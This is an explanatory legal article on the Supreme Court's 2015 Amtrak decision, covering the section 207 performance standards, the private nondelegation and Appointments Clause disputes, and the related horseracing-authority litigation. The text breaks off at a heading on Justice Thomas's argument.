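# Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads (2015) and Amtrak's power to help write railroad performance standards

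## Amtrak, the freight railroads and the 2008 law

The Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Transportation v. Association of American Railroads* (2015) is one of four appellate rulings in a long lawsuit over who may write rules for American railroads. In 2008 Congress told Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, and the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), an agency in the Department of Transportation, to jointly write performance standards for passenger trains. Amtrak runs most of its trains on track owned by other companies, mainly freight railroads. Under the new law, late trains could expose those companies to a federal investigation and to damages. The freight railroads sued, arguing that Congress had given government power to a business with a stake in the outcome. To rule on that argument, the courts first had to decide whether Amtrak is a private business.

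### Why Amtrak runs on other companies' track

Before 1970 the private railroads that hauled freight also ran the passenger trains. They were common carriers, companies with a legal duty to serve the public, and although many wanted to drop passenger routes, they could not do so without permission from the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), then the federal regulator, or a state regulator. Between about 1950 and 1970 highways and airlines took their passengers while trucks competed for their freight, as the Environmental Law and Policy Center, an advocacy group, recounted in a Supreme Court brief supporting the government. In 1968 the ICC warned that large parts of the country would soon lose their last passenger trains.

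Congress created Amtrak in the Rail Passenger Service Act of 1970, and its trains began running in May 1971. Railroads could give up their passenger service, and in return they had to let Amtrak use their tracks and facilities. If Amtrak and a railroad couldn't agree on rates, the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) set them. The federal Surface Transportation Board (STB) took over that role in 1996.

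A railroad that owns track Amtrak runs on is called a host railroad. Newman testified to the House transportation committee that about 97% of Amtrak's 22,300-mile network is on lines belonging to freight railroads and regional transportation authorities. Those lines carried over 70% of Amtrak's train-miles (one train traveling one mile) in 2019. The share of train-miles is lower because Amtrak's trains are most concentrated on the Northeast Corridor between Washington and Boston, where Amtrak owns most of the track.

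When two trains need the same track, the host railroad's dispatchers decide which goes first. Amtrak (2025) complains that they often hold a passenger train in a siding, or leave it behind a slow freight train for 50 to 100 miles. Congress heard similar complaints in 1973 and gave Amtrak's trains preference over freight in using a line, junction or crossing, except in an emergency. A railroad can ask the STB for relief. If the STB finds, after an opportunity for a hearing, that preference would materially lessen the quality of freight service to shippers, it must set reasonable terms for both sides.

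The scope of the preference duty is still disputed. The AAR's president told Congress in 1973 that railroads already put Amtrak first, even when that delayed freight. Freight companies now argue that preference was never absolute. According to *Class I railroads see red over Amtrak's views on passenger train preference*, the freight railroad BNSF cites 1973 testimony in which Amtrak's own president called the question of freight interference "complicated".

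### Section 207, step by step

By 2008, Amtrak trains had had legal preference over freight trains for 35 years, yet its long-distance trains were on time less than 40% of the time, according to the Environmental Law and Policy Center. That October, Congress passed the Passenger Rail Investment and Improvement Act, and section 207 of the Act set up a procedure for measuring these delays.

The FRA and Amtrak had 180 days to "jointly" develop metrics and minimum standards for passenger service. A metric is a measure, such as the share of trains that arrive on time, and a standard is the lowest acceptable score on it. Neither could issue anything without the other's consent, unless an arbitrator stepped in. They had to consult the STB, the host railroads, the states, Amtrak's employees and their organizations, and passenger groups, none of which had a vote. Congress also required the metrics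 to cover cost recovery and ridership on each route, on-time performance, and train delays on each host's lines.

If the drafting was not finished within the 180 days, any party involved in it could ask the STB to appoint an arbitrator, whose decision would be binding. The law did not require the arbitrator to be a government official, which later drew constitutional objections.

Once the standards were finished, Amtrak and its host railroads had to incorporate them "to the extent practicable" into their access and service agreements. These agreements set what Amtrak pays to use the track, and older law requires them to include a penalty for untimely performance. The phrase "to the extent practicable" was open to interpretation. Metro-North, a New York commuter railroad, asked for confirmation that the new standards would not override its existing on-time agreements with Amtrak. The Federal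 Railroad Administration responded in *Metrics and Standards for Intercity Passenger Rail Service* (2010) only by repeating the statutory sentence.

The FRA and Amtrak published a draft on March 13, 2009, allowed 14 days for comment and received 17 submissions. The final version took effect on May 12, 2010, more than a year past the deadline. Even so, nobody ever invoked the arbitration clause, as the Department of Justice noted in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

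### The May 2010 standards

The document covered finances, customer satisfaction and much else, but the freight railroads cared most about punctuality. The required on-time rate depended on the type of route and rose over four years:

| Route type | Fiscal year 2010 | Fiscal year 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Acela (the fast Northeast Corridor service) | 90% | 95% |
| Other Northeast Corridor routes | 85% | 90% |
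| Other corridor routes | 80% | 90% |
| Long-distance routes | 80% | 85% |

A train counted as on time if it reached the end of its run no more than 10 minutes late on a trip of up to 250 miles, or 30 minutes late on a trip of 551 miles or more. From fiscal 2012 the same percentages applied at every station along the way, with a tolerance of 15 minutes (10 for Acela). A separate test required a route's average speed, counting lateness, to stay at or above its 2008 level, to keep anyone from reducing lateness just by adding time to the timetable.

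Outside the Northeast Corridor, the delays for which a host railroad was responsible could not exceed 900 minutes per 10,000 train-miles on a route. For a train that covers 500 miles of one freight company's track, the limit would be 900 × 500 ÷ 10,000, or 45 minutes. The limit applied to the average over a quarter, so a host could hold one train for an hour if it delayed others less. With one train a day in each direction, the host would be allowed about 8,190 minutes of delay over a 91-day quarter, and a single four-hour hold would use up the allowance of more than five trains.

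The FRA and Amtrak derived the limit from 2008 data. They plotted each route's quarterly on-time rate against its host-caused delay and fitted a curve. An on-time rate of 80% corresponded to 690 minutes of delay, which they rounded to 700 for the draft. After the hosts and some states objected, they raised the limit from 700 to 900 minutes to allow for differences among routes, seasonal swings and routine track work. On the same curve, 900 minutes corresponded to an on-time rate of only about 70%, so a host could stay within its delay limit on a route that was failing the punctuality test.

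The 2010 limit no longer has legal force, but Amtrak (2026) still uses 900 minutes as its target when it grades host railroads. Mathews (2026) reported in *Surprise! Freight Interference Still Drives Most Delays* that the hosts' figure for March 2026 was 979 minutes. On the 500-mile segment, that comes to about 49 minutes per train.

Amtrak's own conductors logged each delay under a code that assigned responsibility to the host railroad, Amtrak or a third party. Delays caused by freight trains, commuter trains, signal trouble, track maintenance or debris on the line counted against the host. Engine failures and late connections counted against Amtrak. Hosts and state agencies questioned the accuracy of these reports, and the AAR and BNSF wanted the freight companies' own records considered too. The Federal Railroad Administration replied that no other uniform record existed across the whole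 system, and that hosts could use their own data to contest particular entries.

### From late trains to damages

If a long-distance train is on time 74% of the time in one quarter, nothing happens. If the figure is 71% in the next quarter, the STB may open an investigation on its own initiative. It must open one if it receives a complaint from Amtrak, another intercity passenger operator, a freight railroad that hosts Amtrak, or a body for which Amtrak runs the service, such as a state.

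Congress wrote this 80% threshold into the enforcement provision itself. Failing to meet the section 207 standards for two consecutive quarters had the same effect, so the standards Amtrak and the FRA developed also affected enforcement. A train that was on time 83% of the time would meet the statutory threshold but fail an 85% standard.

The STB then investigates why the train is late and whether the host or Amtrak could reasonably fix the cause. It must gather information from all parties and recommend improvements. It can also check the accuracy of the performance data, including the conductors' reports, and examine whether the schedule or congestion caused the delays. The STB may award damages only if it finds that the delays or missed standards resulted from the host's failure to give preference, so the host owes none if the cause is worn-out Amtrak locomotives or an unrealistic timetable.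 In setting the amount, the STB considers Amtrak's financial loss and what would deter the host from doing it again. It may order the host to pay Amtrak, which must spend the money on the routes where the delays occurred.

A missed standard could therefore lead to a case, but a railroad was liable only if it had violated the 1973 duty. The two sides later disputed whether such standards count as regulation.

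The standards did appear to change the railroads' behavior. Railroad officials attested that the standards were affecting their operations, and the Environmental Law and Policy Center credited the standards with raising on-time performance in 2012 to 88.7% systemwide and 81.2% on long-distance routes. By June 2014, after an appeals court had ruled against section 207, the rates had dropped to 69.7% systemwide and 41.2% on long-distance routes. The timing suggests that the standards helped, but freight demand may also have affected punctuality. Punctuality had already improved in fiscal 2009, before the standards existed, and the AAR had told the FRA that rates above 80% historically came when freight demand was down.

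### The lawsuit and the older cases behind it

The Association of American Railroads (AAR), the trade association of the large freight railroads, sued the Department of Transportation and the FRA in August 2011. Amtrak is also a member of the AAR, but the AAR sued only on behalf of its large freight members. It claimed that section 207 placed rulemaking power in a private entity that "participates in the very industry it is supposed to regulate". It also claimed that giving an interested private party coercive power over other companies violated their Fifth Amendment right to due process. As pleaded, both claims depended on Amtrak being private.

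The first claim relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give regulatory power to a private body. The doctrine is based on Article I of the Constitution, which vests legislative power in Congress. Courts let Congress delegate much of that power to government agencies but have been stricter about delegation to private bodies. Both sides argued over three Supreme Court cases, which left it unclear how strict the limit on private delegation was.

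In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required every coal producer to accept maximum hours and minimum wages negotiated by part of the industry. The producers of more than two-thirds of the annual tonnage and the representatives of more than half the miners could together set these terms without government approval.

In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a law under which the Secretary of Agriculture wrote tobacco inspection standards, which applied to a given market only if two-thirds of the growers voting in a referendum approved. The Court also upheld a law in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940) that let coal producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change.

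On May 31, 2012, Judge James Boasberg of the federal district court in Washington ruled against the AAR on both claims. He rejected the due process claim under *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation*, a 1995 case in which the Supreme Court held that Amtrak counts as part of the government where individual rights are at stake. Because Amtrak was part of the government for this purpose, no private party was wielding power.

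On the nondelegation claim, Boasberg did not decide whether Amtrak was private. He held that section 207 would stand even if Amtrak were, because the government kept control. Without arbitration, Amtrak could not issue standards without the FRA, and only the STB could impose penalties. He conceded that the word "jointly" made it hard to call Amtrak the FRA's subordinate, and said the case might have been harder if the two agencies' involvement had been the only government control. The deciding factor was the government's control over Amtrak itself, through its board, stock and subsidies.

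Late in the briefing, the AAR had also argued that Amtrak's financial interest violated due process even if Amtrak was a government body, and that if it was one, its structure violated the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are appointed. Boasberg declined to consider these arguments because they were not in the complaint, though he remarked in passing that the risk of bias looked remote. The AAR won on versions of both arguments on appeal four years later.

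Judge Patricia Millett of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, traced most of the case's later course in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (2018), the last appellate ruling. The final entry below comes from the Federal Railroad Administration's *Metrics and Minimum Standards for Intercity Passenger Rail Service* (2020), whose 80% standard remains in the agency's *FY26 Q2 Methodology Report* (2026).

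| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2012 | The district court upholds section 207. |
| July 2013 | The D.C. Circuit reverses, holding that Amtrak is private and cannot hold this power. |
| March 2015 | The Supreme Court holds that Amtrak is governmental for this purpose and sends the case back. |
| 2016 | The D.C. Circuit again finds section 207 unconstitutional, now under the Due Process and Appointments Clauses. |
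| March 2017 | The district court vacates the 2010 standards and declares the whole drafting process unconstitutional. |
| July 2018 | The D.C. Circuit strikes out only the arbitration clause and leaves the rest of section 207 in force. |
| November 2020 | The FRA publishes new standards: 80% of customers must arrive within 15 minutes of schedule. |

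## Whether Amtrak is private or part of the government

The district court had upheld section 207 because, it reasoned, the government kept control of the standards whether or not Amtrak was private. On July 2, 2013, three judges of the D.C. Circuit rejected that reasoning, so they had to decide whether Amtrak was private or part of the government. Judge Janice Rogers Brown wrote their opinion.

### The 2013 ruling

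Brown began with a hypothetical in which Congress let General Motors and the Department of Transportation jointly write rules for every carmaker, and left any disagreement to an unnamed arbitrator. At oral argument, the government's lawyer had defended even that arrangement, after some hesitation. The AAR argued that Amtrak, as a private company, was in the same position as General Motors.

Both sides accepted that Congress may not give regulatory power to a private body, but they disagreed about how much a private body may help with regulation before it is exercising that power. When Congress delegates to an agency, it only has to supply an "intelligible principle", a general instruction to guide the agency's choices, and courts nearly always find one. Brown held that no such instruction can make a delegation to a private body constitutional, because the Constitution gives private bodies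 no executive power. A private body may advise an agency, which must make the decision itself.

She then compared section 207 with the two schemes that the Supreme Court had upheld. The tobacco growers in *Currin* could block the government's rules but did not write them. The coal producers in *Adkins* proposed prices, but the commission could change them. Amtrak could both help write the standards and block changes to them, so the FRA could not have adopted a different limit on delays without Amtrak's agreement.

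The government replied that section 207 merely combined features that the Supreme Court had already approved. Brown answered by citing *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010). In that case, the Court struck down a law that gave members of an accounting board two layers of protection from dismissal, although it had previously allowed each layer on its own. The Court also counted the arrangement's novelty against it. Brown found no case in which a private body had made rules on equal terms with an agency. She conceded that no court had struck down such a scheme either, perhaps because none had existed.

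Brown thought the arbitration clause made the problem worse. Because the arbitrator could be a private person, standards could have taken effect without the consent of any government official. She also thought the clause had influenced the drafting even though it was never used, because it gave the FRA a reason to compromise rather than risk leaving the decision to an arbitrator it had no part in choosing.

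She was also not persuaded by the argument that the standards imposed no liability by themselves. The Supreme Court had struck down the private wage-setting in *Carter Coal* even though the government enforced it. The preference duty was old and broad, and the standards determined how the STB would enforce it.

On Amtrak's status, Brown acknowledged that much of the evidence supported the government's position. The President appointed most of the board, and Amtrak would have failed without federal money. The government held all 109,396,994 preferred shares, each convertible into 10 common shares. Four other owners held the 9,385,694 common shares. If the government had converted its shares, it would have held more than 99% of the common stock.

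But Congress had declared by statute that Amtrak "is not a department, agency, or instrumentality of the United States Government" and must operate as a for-profit corporation. The panel treated those declarations as decisive. Amtrak described itself the same way in its handbook on public records requests, and Brown noted that its web address ended in .com, not .gov.

Her best argument for why the label should matter was that voters can hold the government responsible for its rules only if they can tell which rules are the government's. If Congress declares by statute that Amtrak is not part of the government and then lets it help write standards, Congress and the President can blame a company for any that prove unpopular. The public also expects officials to be disinterested, but Amtrak had instructions to seek profit. The D.C. Circuit took up that conflict again in 2016.

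*Lebron*, the 1995 case that treated Amtrak as part of the government, was the obvious obstacle to treating it as private. Brown read the case as refusing to let the government evade the First Amendment by acting through a corporation. She reasoned that calling Amtrak governmental in the AAR's case would instead help Congress evade accountability, because it could delegate power while denying responsibility for the results. She also distinguished individual rights, which forbid the government to do things otherwise within its power, from the limit on delegation, which marks where Congress's power ends. Because the panel ruled on delegation, it did not reach the AAR's due process claim.

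### The government's two answers

In its Supreme Court petition of March 2014, the Department of Justice first argued that section 207 was valid even if Amtrak was private. The Court had not struck down a federal law for delegating power to a private party since *Carter Coal*, nearly 80 years earlier, and it had more than once upheld laws that gave private parties a veto. In *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939), it approved minimum milk prices that took effect only if two-thirds of the producers in an area agreed. The department argued that it made no sense to let Congress require the consent of many private parties but not of one.

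The government cited *Adkins* and a 1908 case to support letting private parties draft rules, as opposed to veto them. The 1908 case concerned drawbars, the bars that couple railroad cars. Congress had let a private railway association set the standard drawbar height, and railroads that failed to comply faced fines. The Supreme Court quickly rejected a challenge to that law.

These precedents support a private veto more than joint authorship. Milk producers and tobacco growers could only accept or refuse what the government had written. The drawbar case is closer to joint authorship because the association's choice bound other companies, but the height of a coupling is a narrow technical matter. The department argued that Amtrak had a natural role because the standards measured its own performance. The standards for customer satisfaction and finances did, but the 900-minute limit measured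 delays for which the host railroads were responsible.

The department also argued that the arbitration clause gave the government the advantage in any deadlock, because a federal board would appoint the arbitrator. It said courts could avoid a constitutional problem by reading "an arbitrator" to mean a government official. Brown had already rejected that reading as a rewriting of the statute.

The department also argued that Amtrak was not private. It said Congress's description of Amtrak could settle matters within Congress's control, such as whether a particular statute applied to Amtrak, but not constitutional questions, because Congress could then choose when constitutional limits applied. The department pointed to the accounting board in *Free Enterprise Fund*, which the Supreme Court treated as part of the government even though Congress had declared that it was not a government agency.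 That precedent was not conclusive, because the parties in that case had agreed on the point. *Lebron* was more useful, but the government had barely relied on it in the D.C. Circuit, which Brown called strange.

### Kennedy's opinion and the use of *Lebron*

On March 9, 2015, the Supreme Court ruled for the government on Amtrak's status. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for eight justices. Justice Clarence Thomas agreed only with the result and wrote a separate opinion.

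Kennedy did not start from the statutory label. He examined who owned Amtrak, who ran it and what it had to do:

| Subject | Facts Kennedy weighed |
|---|---|
| Stock | The Secretary of Transportation held all the preferred stock and most of the common stock. |
| Board | It had nine members: the Secretary, seven others whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent, and Amtrak's president, whom those eight chose. |
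| Removal | The executive branch had concluded that the President could dismiss the appointed members without cause. |
| Statutory goals | Amtrak had to provide efficient passenger service, keep subsidies down, offer reduced fares to elderly and disabled people, and ensure mobility in national disasters. |
| Daily operations | Congress required a route between Louisiana and Florida, ranked seven considerations for improving the Northeast Corridor, and generally required American-made materials in purchases above $1 million. |
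| Oversight | Amtrak had to send annual reports to Congress and the President, answer public records requests and maintain an inspector general. Congress also held frequent hearings on its budget, routes and prices. |
| Money | Amtrak had received more than $41 billion in federal subsidies in its first 43 years, and recently more than $1 billion a year. |

The entry on common stock doesn't match the 2013 opinion. Brown wrote in that opinion, citing Amtrak's financial statements, that four owners held the outstanding common shares, which they had acquired from railroads. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument because the government could obtain so many common shares by converting its preferred stock.

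Kennedy relied on the combination of facts and did not say how many of them would have been enough. Some are weak evidence on their own, since a private defense contractor may also depend on federal money and have to buy American materials. The President's power to choose and dismiss most of a company's directors is much rarer outside government.

*Lebron* supplied the legal rule. Amtrak had refused to let an artist install a politically controversial display in New York's Penn Station. When the artist sued under the First Amendment, Amtrak cited the statute saying it was not a government agency. The Supreme Court held that Congress could not make the final decision on Amtrak's status, because otherwise the government could shed its constitutional obligations simply by forming a corporation. The Court looked instead at who had created Amtrak, for what purpose, and who appointed its directors.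 Kennedy read *Lebron* to mean that "the practical reality of federal control and supervision prevails" over Congress's disclaimer.

But *Lebron* concerned free speech, and Brown had argued that limits on delegation were different. Kennedy answered her with one sentence from *Bond v. United States* (2011), to the effect that the separation of powers also protects individuals. That is a thin reply to her careful distinction, and his holding supports a better one. A government body must follow the constitutional rules for government bodies when it uses its power, so classing Amtrak as governmental did not let Congress escape review. The AAR just had to rely on different rules. On accountability, Kennedy responded that the political branches already controlled Amtrak's board, mission and budget.

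### What the Court did not decide

Kennedy limited the holding to the constitutional issues in the case, so it did not make Amtrak an agency under ordinary statutes. He cited with approval a 2004 ruling by John Roberts, then a D.C. Circuit judge, that Amtrak was not the government under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

The Court did not uphold section 207 either. It vacated the 2013 ruling because Brown had wrongly treated Amtrak as private, but it did not decide whether she was right about how much power a private body may hold. The justices therefore left open whether a private railroad could have written the standards jointly with the FRA, with or without an arbitrator.

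The Court also did not decide whether the standards amounted to regulation, which the government denied. It sent the AAR's remaining objections back to the D.C. Circuit, to the extent that the AAR had properly preserved them. These objections concerned the arbitration clause, the way Amtrak's president was chosen, and a for-profit company's power over its own industry.

### Private bodies since the 2015 decision

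The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes two approaches courts have since used to decide whether other organizations are public or private. Some courts apply the three elements of *Lebron*, asking whether Congress created the corporation by statute, did so for governmental objectives, and kept permanent authority for the government to appoint a majority of the directors. Others follow the 2015 decision and consider a wider range of ties to the government. In 2021 the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, used *Lebron* to find that the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were not government actors. The Supreme Court used *Lebron* in *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) to treat a student loan corporation as part of the state of Missouri.

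If a body is private, the question that Kennedy left open arises again. The Supreme Court addressed it in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications carriers must pay into a fund that makes service available across the country. A private nonprofit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates the fund's expenses and projects the carriers' revenues, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses those figures to set what carriers owe. The challengers argued that the company was exercising government power.

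The Court disagreed. Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan (2026) set out its reasons in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*. The FCC appointed the company's board, approved its budget, and could review its work afresh and revise its projections. The company made no policy and had to follow the FCC's directions. The challengers complained that the FCC rubber-stamped the figures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court thought it enough that the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval, even if the FCC gave it freely.

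The Court drew this test from *Carter Coal* and *Adkins*, and it would not clearly settle the case if Amtrak were private. No standard could take effect without the FRA's approval unless the dispute went to arbitration, which helps the government. But the Court also stressed that the FCC alone made the decisions while the company advised. The FRA, by contrast, could not revise a proposal over Amtrak's objection, and setting an acceptable level of delay is a policy choice. On that reasoning, Brown's conclusion about joint drafting looks defensible, even though she was wrong to treat Amtrak as private.

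### The horse-racing cases

The Amtrak litigation has more directly influenced a dispute over horseracing regulation. In the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020, Congress authorized a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write national rules on doping, medication and racetrack safety, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Horse owners' groups and several states sued, arguing that Congress had given government power to a private body.

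In 2022 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the rulemaking scheme. The FTC could reject a proposed rule that was inconsistent with the Act, but not because it disagreed with the policy. When commenters objected to the rules on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's views. Congress then allowed the FTC to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have both held that this change fixed the problem. Section 207 gave the FRA no comparable power over Amtrak.

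The two courts disagree about enforcement. The authority and its private contractor can investigate, issue subpoenas, search property and impose fines, and the authority can sue for injunctions. By June 2026 the authority's website listed 3,307 enforcement rulings. An administrative law judge, and then the FTC, may review a penalty afresh. The penalty takes effect immediately unless one of them suspends it.

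Duncan, who wrote the Fifth Circuit's opinion, thought the FTC's review came too late. In one case investigators searched a horsewoman's barn and her mother's car, and she received a $55,000 fine and a 48-month ban. She later settled, so the FTC never ruled on the sanction. Duncan compared the arrangement to a town that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, subject to later review by the police, where the enthusiasts would clearly be enforcing the law.

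On December 17, 2025, the Sixth Circuit gave more weight to who makes the final decision. Bloomberg Law's *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional* (2025) reported that Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton, writing for a unanimous court, said the authority yields to FTC supervision. Because the challengers had attacked the law on its face, they had to prove that it could never operate validly. The judges thought a sanction subject to FTC review was one valid use. They added that the FTC could write a rule requiring the authority to seek permission before any enforcement action. Duncan replied that an agency cannot use a regulation to change a division of power that Congress put in the statute.

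*Consumers' Research* gives Duncan some support, because the fund administrator's figures had no effect until the FCC acted, whereas an investigator can search a barn without asking the FTC. The Sixth Circuit's stronger argument is that anyone who challenges a whole law before the agency has used all its powers bears a heavy burden.

Duncan drew on both the 2013 ruling and the 2015 decision. He adopted Brown's test from the 2013 ruling, under which a private body may act only as an aid to an agency that can approve, disapprove or modify its work. He reasoned that the Supreme Court had vacated her opinion only because of Amtrak's status, and that her analysis of private delegation "remains sound". Although a vacated opinion binds no court, Brown's test is now part of the Fifth Circuit's case law.

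Duncan used *Lebron*, and Kennedy's reading of it, to decide whether the authority was private. Gulf Coast Racing, one of the plaintiffs, argued that it was governmental, so its directors had to be appointed under the Appointments Clause. Duncan disagreed, because the authority's founders had incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the Act, to deal with problems in their industry, and the federal government appoints none of its directors. Gulf Coast therefore lost its appointments claim, but the horse owners could still use the private nondelegation doctrine. The Supreme Court had classified Amtrak as governmental, which ruled out a private nondelegation claim but left the Appointments Clause claim open.

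The Supreme Court has intervened but has not yet settled the dispute. In October 2024, it suspended an earlier Fifth Circuit ruling against the authority (Hegarty, 2024, *U.S. Supreme Court grants stay, keeping HISA rules in place, for now*). In June 2025, it sent decisions by the Fifth, Sixth and Eighth Circuits back for reconsideration in light of *Consumers' Research*. The Sixth Circuit upheld the Act again, and on June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit again struck down the enforcement provisions. The Eighth Circuit had not yet ruled by then. The State of Oklahoma (2026) has asked the justices to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, and the federal government has asked them to reverse the Fifth Circuit's. Both requests were pending on September 8, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service.

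## What Justices Alito and Thomas said was still unresolved

Once the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government, the freight railroads could no longer win by calling it a private company, but they could still argue that it broke the rules for government bodies. Justice Samuel Alito joined Kennedy's opinion in full but wrote separately to explain which rules Amtrak might be breaking. Justice Clarence Thomas thought Amtrak's status was the wrong issue.

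Alito discussed two of the three objections that Kennedy left for the D.C. Circuit, those to the arbitration clause and to how Amtrak's president is chosen. He did not argue the third, that due process barred Amtrak from regulating its own industry. The Association of American Railroads' *Brief for Respondent* made that argument, although the Court had not agreed to hear it. In 2016, the D.C. Circuit adopted it as one of two grounds for ruling against section 207.

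### Accountability and the oath of office

Alito began with the principle that "Liberty requires accountability." Brown had also relied on accountability in 2013 to argue that courts should take Congress at its word when it calls Amtrak private. Alito concluded instead that if Congress passes off a government operation as a company, courts should ignore the label and hold the people who run it to the rules for government officers.

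One such rule is that every executive officer must swear to support the Constitution. The Constitution also requires the President to give every officer a commission, the formal document of appointment. Alito thought these steps mattered because they set people who use government power apart from ordinary citizens. He cited an 1874 opinion by the Attorney General that an elected representative does not become a member of the House until he takes the oath. He also noted that the first statute Congress passed, in 1789, was about oaths.

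The AAR had told the Court that Amtrak's directors took no oath and instead owed a duty to the corporation, and the government did not respond. Alito acknowledged that there might be an answer, but the later rulings did not provide one because none of the three claims the AAR pressed after the Supreme Court's decision concerned oaths. If this was a defect, it would have been easy to fix for the future by having the directors swear the oath and the President commission them.

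### The arbitrator dilemma

Section 207 did not say whether the arbitrator had to be a public official, but Alito thought the clause was probably unconstitutional either way.

A private arbitrator could have imposed the 900-minute delay limit over the FRA's objection. Alito wrote that there is "not even a fig leaf of constitutional justification" for letting a private person make binding rules, because a private person has neither legislative nor executive power. Agencies also write rules that look much like laws, but he reasoned that courts can treat their rulemaking as a use of the power the Constitution gives the executive branch.

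The government repeated its argument that courts should read "arbitrator" to mean a government official, and did not defend the use of a private one. Under the STB's existing arbitration program, however, arbitrators were expected to come from outside the government. The Association of American Railroads cited a law under which the Secretary of Agriculture arbitrates disputes over sugar marketing, as proof that Congress knew how to require a government arbitrator when it wanted one. The government answered in the Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* (2014) that the sugar law supported its own reading, because it showed that an arbitrator can be an official.

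Alito thought the government's reading strained the ordinary meaning of "arbitrator." Even if courts accepted it, he doubted that a public arbitrator would be constitutional. Anyone who exercises "significant authority" under federal law is an officer of the United States. An officer with no supervisor is a principal officer, whom the President must appoint with the Senate's consent. The arbitrator's decision would be binding, so Alito could find no supervisor. The arbitrator would therefore be a principal officer, whom the STB could not appoint.

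Nobody had ever used the clause, but Alito agreed with Brown that the AAR could still challenge it because the clause was meant to force a compromise. He relied on *Metropolitan Washington Airports Authority v. Citizens for Abatement of Aircraft Noise* (1991), which concerned a review board that could veto an airport authority's master plan. The Supreme Court let opponents of the plan sue because the authority's directors had known about the veto and this had "undoubtedly influenced" them. Alito did not identify anything the FRA had conceded for fear of arbitration, and under this reasoning he did not need to. In the 2018 ruling, Millett gave the simpler reason that the AAR had challenged the statute as written, so it didn't matter whether anyone had used the clause.

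### The 2016 ruling on the arbitrator

The D.C. Circuit adopted Alito's objection on April 29, 2016, in *Association of American Railroads v. United States Department of Transportation* (Brown, 2016). The court could have rejected the claim on procedural grounds, because the AAR had not raised it in the district court. It agreed to hear the claim mainly because the government had not objected. Government lawyers had argued the merits for more than eight pages of their brief without mentioning that the claim was late.

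Brown stood by her 2013 analysis of private power, but she assumed for the sake of argument that the STB would choose an official as arbitrator. She concluded that this person would be an officer because the arbitrator would have the final decision on the standards, which would immediately affect the freight railroads' obligations.

Brown then had to decide whether the arbitrator was a principal or an inferior officer. Under *Edmond v. United States* (1997), an inferior officer's work is "directed and supervised at some level" by people whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. Section 207 gave no one, including the STB, power to review the arbitrator's decision, so the arbitrator was a principal officer, whom the STB could not appoint. Alito had also wondered whether the STB was independent enough to appoint any officer. Brown held that it was, so it could have appointed an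 inferior officer.

The government replied that the arbitrator's job was of a "limited nature", confined to a single dispute over one set of standards. Brown answered that the government had confused two tests. The amount of authority a person has determines whether they are an officer, while supervision determines whether they are a principal or inferior one. She conceded that it "may seem peculiar" to require a presidential nomination and a Senate vote for such a minor post. But under her test, Congress could simply let the STB review the arbitrator's decision instead.

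In 2014 the Department of Justice also argued that the STB could dismiss the arbitrator, because the power to appoint implies the power to remove. Brown did not discuss this argument, which probably would not have changed the result, since dismissing an arbitrator would not undo a binding decision. In 2018 the D.C. Circuit struck down the arbitration clause and left the rest of section 207 in force.

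### Amtrak's president

When Amtrak and the FRA wrote the 2010 standards, Amtrak's board included its president, whom the other eight directors had chosen. Alito argued that every member of a board that heads an agency must be a principal officer, because any member might cast the deciding vote. If the other eight had split four to four over the limit on delays, Amtrak's president would have decided the matter without Senate confirmation.

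The government answered in a footnote that Amtrak's president was an inferior officer because the other directors could dismiss him at any time. It cited a 1991 ruling in which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected an Appointments Clause challenge to the Postal Service's arrangement. Nine governors appointed by the President chose the Postmaster General, who then sat on the board with them.

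Alito thought the threat of dismissal meant little when the vote was tied, because the side that Amtrak's president had joined would have no reason to remove him. In the four-to-four example, the losing side would not have the votes to do it alone. This is a good answer to the argument about control, but Alito did not discuss the postal case, the government's closest precedent.

Alito also questioned whether Amtrak was a department. Congress may let only the President, the courts or the heads of departments appoint inferior officers, and a department cannot be subordinate to another part of the executive branch. Amtrak might be subordinate, because it might have to give way to an arbitrator whom the STB had appointed, and the Secretary of Transportation sat on its board and could exempt it from the rule on buying American-made materials. Alito called the question difficult and did not try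 to answer it.

Congress changed the board before any court ruled on these objections. According to govinfo's *Title 49—Transportation*, the official text of federal transportation law, a law of December 4, 2015, expanded the board from nine members to ten. It raised the number of directors appointed by the President with the Senate's consent from seven to eight, not counting the Secretary of Transportation, and took away the Amtrak president's vote.

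The D.C. Circuit had heard the case only weeks earlier. In April 2016 it declined to decide whether the board was validly constituted, because it had already found section 207 unconstitutional on other grounds. When the AAR raised the question again in 2018, Millett held that it was moot because no live dispute remained. The district court had since vacated the 2010 standards, and only presidential appointees would vote on new ones. If the 2010 standards had still been in place, the 2015 law alone would not have made the question moot, because Amtrak's president had had a vote on them.

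The board still appoints Amtrak's president and other officers. No ruling in the case decided whether Amtrak is a department that can appoint officers of the United States.

### Thomas's argument about legislative power

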